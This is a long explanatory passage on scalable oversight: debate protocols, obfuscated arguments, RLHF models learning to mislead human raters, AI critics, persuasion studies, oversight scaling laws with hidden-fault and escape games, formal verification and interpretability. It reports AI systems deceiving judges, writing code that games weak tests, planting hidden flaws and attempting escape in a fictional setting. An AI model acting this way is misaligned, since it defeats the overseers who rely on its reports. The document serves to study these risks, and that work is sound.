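
The model leaves out two reasons why more time might not be enough. One is that a judge may lack relevant information, which the model provides in full. In the diamond vault example, the video leaves some of it out, but an honest second system that had detected the tampering could report it, as could a person inside the vault.

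The theoretical model of debate also gives the judge a reliable rule for deciding the last step. Irving and colleagues worry that some arguments may rest on ways of reasoning that people don't yet understand. A debater would then first have to convince the judge that the reasoning was sound. If people could never learn to recognise that, they couldn't judge such arguments however long they had. Debate might not help either, since it needs a judge who can recognise the truth at the end. Irving and colleagues call their use of complexity classes an analogy, and leave the question of whether real judges are good enough to experiments with people.

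### Has anyone proved that the classes differ?

The saving may be exponential, but this is not certain, because nobody has proved that P, NP and PSPACE are different. Everything in P is in NP, and everything in NP is in PSPACE, but all three could be the same class. If P equalled PSPACE, a judge working alone could settle in polynomial time everything that debate can settle.

Almost no experts expect P to equal PSPACE. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is 96% confident that P and NP differ. He should be at least as confident that P and PSPACE differ, since PSPACE contains NP.

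AI systems proved several major results in this area in 2026, but none of them separated these classes. In October, OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is a standard NP problem: deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly than the hypothesis allows, though still faster than any polynomial. Having someone supply the answer to this problem therefore saves a less than exponential amount of time.

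The difference has no practical effect so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the algorithm achieving OpenAI's main bound amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input.

In November both companies proved that VP and VNP differ. These are algebraic counterparts of P and NP that concern how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain formulas. Researchers had long seen such a proof as a step towards separating P from NP, but in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow writes that this one doesn't provide a technique for doing so. On 3 December he described P versus NP as still open, and he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

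Proving whether P equals NP would not by itself settle how much a limited judge can check. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP even if the only polynomial-time algorithms were too slow to use. P and NP could also differ while existing programs worked well on the cases people care about. The classes describe how the time needed for the hardest cases grows with problem size, and checking an AI system's work may or may not involve those cases.

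### When neither side can find the flaw

The debate theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest side can always find a flaw if there is one. Real systems can't always do so. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a debater breaks its case into many smaller claims, just one of which is false, and neither side can feasibly work out which.

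Suppose a dishonest debater wants to show that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes nobody knows. The debater divides all the possible smaller factors into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. If all thousand claims were true, the number would be prime. The opponent can quickly show that the number isn't prime, so it knows that one of the claims is false. But finding the false one means locating a factor, and no published method can do that for numbers of this size. If the opponent challenges a range at random, it will almost certainly pick a true claim and lose.

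The judge could also run the quick test, so this lie would fail. Many disputes have no such test, and the judge sees only a long argument in which nobody can point to an error. The dishonest debater can build that argument without knowing where the error is and without being more capable than its opponent.

Obfuscation doesn't arise in the example with a million steps, because an honest system can run the computation and knows the correct state at every midpoint. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras built on this in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, in which both the judge and the honest debater need only polynomial time. The honest debater can win even against an opponent that uses exponentially more computation. But someone must be able to set out the reasoning behind the right answer as a procedure of manageable length. An AI system may instead reach its answer through something like intuition,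 which it can't break down into steps.

The 2023 protocols also cover computations that involve chance, which the 2018 method can't handle. If a simulation includes random events, a dishonest debater can pick a sequence in which every event is plausible but the whole is extremely unlikely. For example, if a million coin tosses all come up heads, checking a single toss would reveal nothing wrong.

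Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 paper's method, doesn't require the honest side to find the false claim. One debater, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover gains only if it can tell where those probabilities are too high or too low. In the 600-digit number example, the estimator can give each of the thousand claims a probability of 99.9%. These estimates allow for one false claim, so the argument no longer shows that the number is prime. The prover can't exploit them because it doesn't know which claim is false either.

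This guarantee holds only for stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusion doesn't change if the probabilities are slightly wrong. Some correct arguments aren't stable, such as a long chain of reasoning in which every step has to be right. Debaters would then have to find a stable argument for the same conclusion, and there may not be one.

### Limits that apply with or without help

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has such a property (*W13 Review*, University of Waterloo lecture slides).

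No checker can always tell whether a program would ever delete a particular file. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program that leaves the file alone eventually stops. We would add an instruction to delete the file at the end of the program, so that the new program deletes the file exactly when the original stops. Turing showed that no general method can determine whether programs stop, so the checker can't exist. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, proves a version of Rice's theorem for software that analyses or verifies other programs.

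An AI critic is also a program, so Rice's theorem limits it as it does a person following a fixed method. Where the theorem applies, then, AI help isn't enough. But the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and people can still verify many individual programs. They can also require an AI to write its code in a form they can check, and reject anything else.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a judge with enough time could in principle follow its behaviour through all of them. A language model likewise accepts a finite number of inputs of any given length, and the same judge could test every one. Both tasks would take far longer than anyone has, so for real machines the obstacle is again practical.

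### Is evaluation easier than generation?

In the 2022 post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike defended OpenAI's assumption that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. He cited the widespread belief that P and NP differ, which would mean that for many problems, checking an answer is easier than finding one.

Leike's evidence from research came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that tested its own reviewing. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, which he considered impressive for about a hundredth of the effort.

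Chance alone could produce much of this agreement. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree on about 63% of them, mostly on rejections. The committees did better than that, but their agreement doesn't show that they were right, because reviewers with the same training may miss the same flaws. Leike claimed only that the principle held for writing a paper that gets into the conference.

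He also gave examples where evaluation is harder. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a scribble is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether a scrambled file contains one. Testing nutritional supplements takes expensive laboratory equipment, so buyers can't evaluate them, and many of those on sale are ineffective or contaminated.

Critics reply that the appeal to P and NP is close to circular. NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so it can't show that most problems are like that. For example, writing a program that stops is easy, but no general method can confirm that an arbitrary program will stop. Defenders answer that a client can ask for a program that obviously stops and reject anything less clear. This works as long as nobody can write a program that only appears clear.

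The more serious objection is that optimising for a reviewer's approval can undo the advantage of evaluation. Suppose that, of all possible ten-page alignment proposals, 2^200 would look promising to a reviewer but only 2^100 of those would work. A process that picked at random from the promising ones would almost never find one that worked. Making the proposals more persuasive wouldn't help, since the bad ones are persuasive too. A longer review would rule out some bad proposals, but it would have to rule out nearly all of them.

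The numbers are invented, and the argument may be too broad, since it would apply equally to human researchers. Researchers try to find something true rather than picking at random from everything that might persuade a colleague, so their proposals are much more likely to work. The objection is therefore strongest against AI systems trained only to win approval. Even for them, the outcome depends on how hard the reviewer is to fool. Convincing work may be easier to produce than correct work when the review is quick, but that may change if well-informed critics have months to look for flaws.

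Leike accepted part of this objection, agreeing that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than work containing honest mistakes. For instance, someone who controls only the random numbers used in a model's training can plant a hidden flaw in the model, and a reviewer who had never heard of the technique would pass the code. Reviewers also can't always run suspicious code to see what it does, because that might be dangerous. Leike thought it could then be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find the flaw.

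How reliable evaluation needs to be also depends on its use. In training, raters can miss many fakes and still reward honest work more than faking on average, as in the earlier example of faked successes. Someone deciding whether to build a superintelligence according to an AI's proposal would need to be far more certain, because a single undetected flaw could be disastrous.

A critic can make the reviewer's job much easier. It may be very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but it is usually easy to confirm one once someone has pointed it out and shown how to exploit it. When the critic reports no flaw, that is reassuring only to the extent that the critic could have found one and would have reported it.

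## Do people judge AI work better with AI help when this is tested?

In most experiments, people have been better at judging AI's work with AI help than without it, but some kinds of help have made no difference. Researchers have rarely compared aided judges with unaided judges who had plenty of time and could look things up. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether people need the help or merely benefit from it.

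### Judges without help

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training a model on human approval makes it better at its task or only better at convincing people. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. Another model wrote programs, and ten computer science and electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. They could run the programs and write their own tests.

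RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it made their mistakes harder to catch. The students accepted 30% of incorrect programs before RLHF and 48% after it. For the passages, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. People's overall error rate on that task reached 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. RLHF with a second reward model, fitted to the preferences of ordinary chatbot users, had a similar effect.

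After training, the first model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when arguing for a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on tests they wrote themselves, and some faulty programs passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the student's tests but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the first test the student tried. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't being careless.

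For programs, Wen and colleagues imitated people's judgments rather than using them directly as the reward. They had noticed that the students usually tried only a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest ones. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. This supports the companies' argument that training against a weak check teaches a model to get past it.

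But the raters did not necessarily need AI. Groups of three to five people had settled the right answers by reading the passages without a time limit, and people had written the tests that exposed the faulty programs. If a developer wanted 100,000 ratings and allowed half an hour for each instead of three minutes, the work would take 50,000 hours instead of 5,000. That is about a year's work for 28 people, which a large company could afford.

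### AI critics

OpenAI had tried a different remedy two years earlier, showing people criticisms written by an AI model. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to list the flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that the writer had planted. People working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, while those who also saw eight of the model's criticisms found it 45% of the time.

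Even with the AI's help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. Haste doesn't fully explain why they missed so many, because there was no time limit and Saunders and colleagues told them to take long enough to cover every possible criticism for at least nine summaries in ten. But they were also told to read only as much of the original text as they needed, and a team determined to find the flaw might have done better.

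An AI critic can also report flaws that aren't there. In this experiment, the people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the aided raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for the unaided raters, so the AI's mistakes did little harm. CriticGPT, OpenAI's later critic for code, also helped people find bugs but sometimes invented them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) mentions this weakness when discussing AI critics in general. A rater who believes an invented bug is real will mark down correct code, and training will then discourage the model from writing such code. Raters can often check a reported bug by running the program, but they have no such quick check for an objection to a research plan.

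People can act only on flaws that a critic describes. The models in the summary experiment were better at recognising a poor summary than at explaining what was wrong with it, and this gap didn't clearly narrow in larger models. More encouragingly, larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though people found those summaries harder to fault.

### Questioning an assistant

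Another kind of help is to let people question an AI system freely. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested this with an Anthropic assistant that often made mistakes. They used a design called sandwiching, in which the AI is better at a task than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the AI without expert help, and experts then check the results. This experiment used answer keys instead of experts for the check.

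Each participant answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the assistant and another 100 without the assistant or any outside source. One group had questions from academic and professional exams, and the other had questions about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone, on average | 57% | 49% |
| The assistant alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
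| One person with the assistant, on average | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the assistant, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Strongest participant alone, left out of the averages | 84% | 89% |
| Experts (estimated), or readers with no time limit | 90% | 94% |

The average participant did much better with AI help. But Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each of the two groups of five because those two did too well alone for the design to work. Without AI, both beat even the aided teams. Bowman and colleagues could not rule out cheating, but they thought the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Leaving them out made sense in a test of whether AI can help people who lack knowledge, but whether people need that help depends on how well the best participants do without it.

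Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the exam results in *Confirmation bias* and found that people who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. One explanation is that people asked more about the harder questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest another, that participants did well by answering when they knew the answer and trusting the assistant when they didn't. That strategy won't help people judge a system that already knows everything they know.

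They then ran their own experiment, in which 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after a conversation with an AI model. But the model's first answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all of them than by judging which ones to trust. Seeing the model's arguments for both possible answers did not improve accuracy overall, though it seemed to help when the model was wrong.

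A second experiment came closer to testing whether people need AI. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received AI-written suggestions for what to look up. Those with the suggestions scored 73%, and those without them scored 74%. Ten other people did the research with no AI help and also scored 73%. Two of those ten scored higher than each of the 106 freelancers.

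Ten people are too few to settle the question, and Recchia and colleagues recruited them separately instead of assigning them at random. The help was also poor, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful, and a current model would probably do better. Still, this is a rare comparison between AI help and ordinary research, and the AI made no difference on average. The freelancers also tended to become more confident in GPT-4's answers as they researched, even when the answers were wrong. They may have taken any detail they could verify as support for the whole answer.

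### Listening to a debate

The theoretical guarantee for debate doesn't cover real models and real judges, so researchers have tested how well it works with them.

Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had debaters argue about a text that the judge could not read. Both groups compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right only half the time. Recchia and colleagues report that judges did better with debate in both studies. Khan's group also found that judges became less accurate as the single adviser became more capable, because they agreed with it more often. By contrast, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

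The judges in these experiments lacked a text they could have understood, so giving them the text would have removed much of their need for help. The results are most relevant to cases like the diamond vault, where a system knows something that people can't see, and less relevant to arguments that people can read but can't follow. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in 2024, using weaker AI models as judges instead of people. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

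More recently, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs. Half of the 68 participants had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. They judged factual claims about the disease before and after an exchange with GPT-4o, which either debated a copy of itself or acted as a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and fell from 61% to 60% with the adviser.

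The adviser's average effect was small because it persuaded many judges whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses largely offset each other. When judges started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 75% switched to it. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49% kept it.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. About half of the participants started with a mistaken view of the topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate and judged it alone. A single adviser again did not improve accuracy. Combining several people's votes, weighted by how confident they were, raised accuracy to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

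Guessing would have been right half the time, so 58% accuracy is a poor basis for trusting a superhuman system. It could still be useful in training, which tolerates more mistakes. People's confidence was also some guide to whether they were right. Across a larger pool of people who had read a debate, the most confident judgements were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident.

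Neither experiment included people who researched the same questions without AI. The researchers compared debate with the judges' own first guesses and with an adviser who was wrong half the time. A session in the COVID-19 experiment lasted about 11 minutes, and someone with a search engine might have learned as much in that time.

A company that wanted to use debate for millions of training examples would probably need AI judges, since people could not read them all. Carro and colleagues got less encouraging results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but most of the other models showed no clear improvement, and one small model fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger models had less room to improve than people did, because they already answered most questions correctly.

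### The danger of a persuasive adviser

People who take advice from an AI system give it a chance to mislead them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In the first, either an AI system or a person tried to change participants' minds about British political issues in a text conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved participants' views by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them by about 13.

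People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. True and false claims were about equally persuasive.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. A company could put similar limits on an AI adviser, and Carro and colleagues capped each turn of their debates at 100 words. But even with limits on length and speed, the AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and short messages leave less room for the evidence a judge needs.

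Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on people's views had shrunk from about 13 points to 2. This decline wouldn't help a rater much, because the developer may use the rating in training long before the rater reconsiders it.

These conversations were about political opinions, which have no agreed correct answers, and nobody argued the other side. So they give more reason for caution about relying on one adviser than about debate. In a debate, an equally persuasive opponent can point out false claims that the judge would miss, unless the two systems cooperate to deceive the judge.

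### When the gap gets wider

The AI systems in most of these experiments were not far beyond what people could check with some effort. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens as the gap between the overseen system and its overseer grows. All their overseers were AI models, so the results concern how well a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one, not how much AI help adds to human judgement.

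Engels and colleagues measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). That chance is 50% when the ratings are equal and about 9% when the opponent is 400 points ahead. Each model had a rating for general ability and separate ratings for how well it played each role in each game, because greater general ability might help an overseer more than its opponent, or the reverse.

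The experiments used four games. In three of them, an overseer judged a debate, inspected code for a deliberately hidden fault, or monitored an AI that was trying to escape from a fictional company. The fourth was Mafia, in which a group of players tries to work out which of them is secretly eliminating the others.

Engels and colleagues used the ratings to estimate the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points stronger in general ability. They allowed oversight in stages where that helped, with each model, once checked, overseeing a slightly stronger one. The estimated chance of success was 52% for debate, 14% for Mafia, 10% for the code inspection and 9% for the escape. Debate's figure is much higher only because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. As the gap widened further, the estimates generally fell, with debate levelling off at about 50%.

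Working in stages succeeds only if every stage does. If three stages each have an 80% chance of success, all three succeed only 51% of the time. That is still better than a single large step with a 30% chance, but it would be a reckless way to oversee a system that could cause a catastrophe.

The differences between the games are more informative than the exact percentages, which shouldn't be read as forecasts because the models were told to play a part and people could often spot the hidden faults in the code easily. More capable models were better at judging debates but no better at winning them, which is promising for oversight. In the code game, greater ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors, mainly because more of the attackers' hidden faults worked.

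### What a known answer rules out

Researchers can't score a judge unless they know the right answer. For the reading tasks, the right answers came from people who had no time limit. Specialists checked the answers in Recchia and colleagues' experiments, and experts compared each COVID-19 claim with scientific papers. In each case, someone could judge the task without the AI help being tested. Experiments like these can therefore show that AI help makes particular people faster or more accurate, but not that it is required in principle.

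Planted flaws partly avoid this problem. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike suggests having an AI make an answer subtly worse and testing whether people can find the change. The researchers know the flaw is there because they asked for it, so nobody has to be able to find it unaided. But an AI critic might recognise signs of tampering instead of understanding the flaw, which would make it look more useful than it is.

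Saunders and colleagues ran a modest version of this test, using flaws that people had planted. In a much harder version, an AI could plant the flaws, and the best available experts could search for them for months without AI help. If they failed, but similar experts with an AI critic succeeded within hours, that would be good evidence that AI help is required in practice. It would not show that AI help is required in principle, because anyone able to recognise a flaw could still find it by exhaustive search.

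## Can a superhuman system be checked without an AI judge?

People can already check some superhuman work without an AI judge. The clearest case is mathematics, where a small program that people wrote can confirm a proof that nobody has read. This works because mathematicians can state precisely what they want proved. Nobody has defined safety for an AI system that precisely. The other methods that avoid an AI judge are either unproven or need AI to do much of the work.

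### Proofs that nobody has to read

Lean's kernel checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules, so people can accept a proof that they couldn't find or understand themselves.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page brief and held back the AI's 250,000-page written draft. At a page an hour, one mathematician would need 125 working years to read the draft. The Chinese science outlet 果壳 reports in *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) that a computer has checked the formal version, which is about 17 million lines of code.

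The best record of what people still have to do comes from another proof. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had long used it without a proof that it makes mathematical sense. According to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, the written version has 1,147 pages. OpenAI gave it and a version in Lean to a committee of five outside experts.

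The committee reported its findings within a month. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, wrote that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. To answer it, they compared the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the written argument.

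Douglas and colleagues found that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work it built on, which a proof checker could not have detected.

A simpler example shows how a valid proof can prove the wrong statement. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. If an AI writes "at most 2" in its Lean definition, every prime forms a pair with itself. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes then proves this weaker statement, and the kernel accepts it.

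Anyone who reads that definition carefully will spot the mistake. Formalizing Yang–Mills theory takes many more definitions, and few people know the subject well enough to check them. The documentation of *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal problem statements, warns that a two-dimensional toy model can satisfy the collection's version of the Yang–Mills problem.

Sometimes the formal theorem isn't even meant to match the advertised one. In October OpenAI also released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, according to a blog post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. The blog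 post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), recommends testing AI-written Lean code before trusting it. As of mid-November, nobody had done this systematically for OpenAI's papers.

The kernel could also be wrong. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton, two computer scientists who have criticised formal verification since 1979, count regress among its fatal flaws, because a checker is itself a program that something else has to check. According to Xena, Lean has already had one bug that made it unsound. Such bugs matter more when the prover is a capable AI, which may search for anything the kernel accepts and find the bug before it finds a proof. But the kernel is small enough for experts to inspect, and people have written separate checkers that can repeat its work, so an AI would have to find a false proof that got past all of them.

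Other critics object that people learn too little from these proofs. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results verified in Lean but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede want a proof to give people insight as well as certainty. That may be right about mathematics, but someone who only needs to know whether a program can leak a password doesn't need that insight.

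AI still produces most of this work. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research* describes projects in which a person chooses the theorem, fixes the definitions and audits the final statement, while AI agents search for the proof and write the code. One project took 35 days and about $15,000 to prove a textbook theorem of algebraic geometry in 5,061 lines. People don't have to judge the argument, because a machine checks it, but they still have to judge the statement being proved.

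### Can anyone state "safe" as a theorem?

Proofs about software can contribute to AI safety. Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code is correct (Computational Complexity, 2026). Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof ran to more than 200,000 lines. Such an operating system could help confine an AI to one part of a computer whether or not the AI is aligned, provided the hardware works as the proof assumes.

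*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get similar assurance about what an AI does in the world. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification in that world model, and people can audit the certificate. It can be a proof that harm is impossible or a limit on the probability of harm.

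For example, an AI might control an insulin pump. The world model is a set of equations for how a patient's blood sugar responds to food, exercise and insulin. The specification might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance per day that blood sugar falls dangerously low. If the verifier shows that the pump meets this limit, nobody has to judge individual doses, however complicated the AI is. But if the equations leave out the effect of alcohol, the pump may harm the patient even though the proof is valid.

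Doctors at least agree on what counts as dangerously low blood sugar, and they can measure it. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model this way. A proof's conclusion holds in the world only as far as its symbols describe the world accurately. To prove that a new molecule could never hurt anyone, researchers would need a far more detailed model of the human body than biologists can provide, along with measurements nobody knows how to take.

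Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, specifications and verifiers by how much assurance each provides. They don't require a perfect model, and a model can include its own uncertainty. Without conflicting with Rice's theorem, developers could also limit an AI to a narrow job, such as balancing a power grid, and refuse to use any system that comes without a certificate.

The approach is much less convincing for a general assistant. Whether an assistant meets a requirement like "never helps anyone build a weapon" depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next. If an AI writes a world model that covers all this, people have to decide whether its millions of lines describe the world correctly. They would probably want an AI's help with that, which brings back the AI judge that the proof was supposed to replace.

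Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the idea with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up. Since 2024, though, the clearest progress has been in writing proofs, where AI agents now do in weeks what used to take specialists years. Writing specifications hasn't become easier by as much. The Yang–Mills committee had to correct a formal statement of a theory that physicists have studied since the 1950s, and no textbook defines what it means for a system to do what its users intend.

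### Learning from a weaker judge's labels

Without a formal definition of what they want, people have to convey it to an AI through examples and ratings, some of which will be wrong. Weak-to-strong generalization is the hope that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels will do better than the labels. If this worked with people as the weak supervisors, they could label hard tasks imperfectly without needing an AI judge.

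The OpenAI experiment in which a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 was a test of this idea. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

The student is the strong model trained on the weak supervisor's labels. The ceiling is the score the same model gets when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 85%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 15/25 = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it scored as well as it would have with correct labels.

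A student can beat its supervisor because it has already learned a lot from text, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. Whether it does depends partly on the kind of mistakes in the labels. If a supervisor gets 40% of yes-or-no questions wrong at random, the true answers are still the simplest pattern in the labels, and a strong student may learn them. If the supervisor instead gets every question about dates wrong, the student can fit the labels better by learning that mistake too.

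Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, such as judging sentiment or drawing inferences | About 0.5 when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 |
| Chess puzzles: finding the best first move | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 with supervisors close to the student's level |
| ChatGPT preference data: predicting which answer people prefer | About 0.1, and hardly ever above 0.2 |

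OpenAI raised the figure for the language benchmarks to nearly 0.8 by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when it disagreed with the supervisor. This helps when the student is right, but it can also reinforce the student's own errors. OpenAI reported that the method didn't work on the preference data, which is a serious limitation because RLHF depends on such data. OpenAI also saw some promise in stopping training early, before the student copied too many errors, and in using a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one.

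Supervising a superhuman model could be harder for people than supervising GPT-4 was for GPT-2. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so human errors may be easier for a future model to imitate than GPT-2's were for GPT-4. Burns and colleagues also point out that GPT-4's training data probably included many human examples of tasks like the ones they tested. A future model's training data won't include examples of superhuman work, so superhuman abilities may be harder to draw out with flawed labels.

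Even experts make labeling errors they don't notice. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 physics problems with unpublished solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to solve nearly 90% of them. When the researchers showed it the human answers to the rest, it produced arguments that those answers were wrong, and it turned out to have solved 49 of the 50. Training a model to match the original answers would have rewarded it for repeating the physicists' mistakes.

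Calculating a PGR requires correct labels for the ceiling, which people don't have on the tasks where they most need the method. They would have to assume that a technique that worked on questions they could answer also worked on the others. Having a score is convenient for research, though, and Anthropic's automated researchers worked on weak-to-strong supervision partly because a program could mark their results.

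People who can't check superhuman work would be relying on good behaviour to carry over from tasks they can rate, and Anthropic has found that it often doesn't. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Burns and colleagues measured something slightly different, since their students answered new questions of the same kind as those in training.

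### Looking inside the model

People could also examine how a system reaches its answers instead of judging the answers. In the diamond vault example, someone who could read the reporter's internal workings might be able to tell whether it looks up where the diamond is or predicts what a person would believe.

Researchers have managed to work out how some very small networks reach their answers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one to add on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 makes 7. By studying its weights, they found that it turned numbers into angles and combined them with rules from trigonometry. To test this explanation, they removed the angles it relied on, and the network failed. Removing everything else instead slightly improved the network's performance.

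Large models have far too many parts for people to check one by one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained a second network to break the activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet into as many as 34 million "features", patterns that each tend to appear with a particular concept. One appeared with mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers turned it up, Claude began describing itself as the bridge. A person can check a feature by reading the passages that activate it and then changing its strength. At a minute each, checking all 34 million would take one person about 280 working years.

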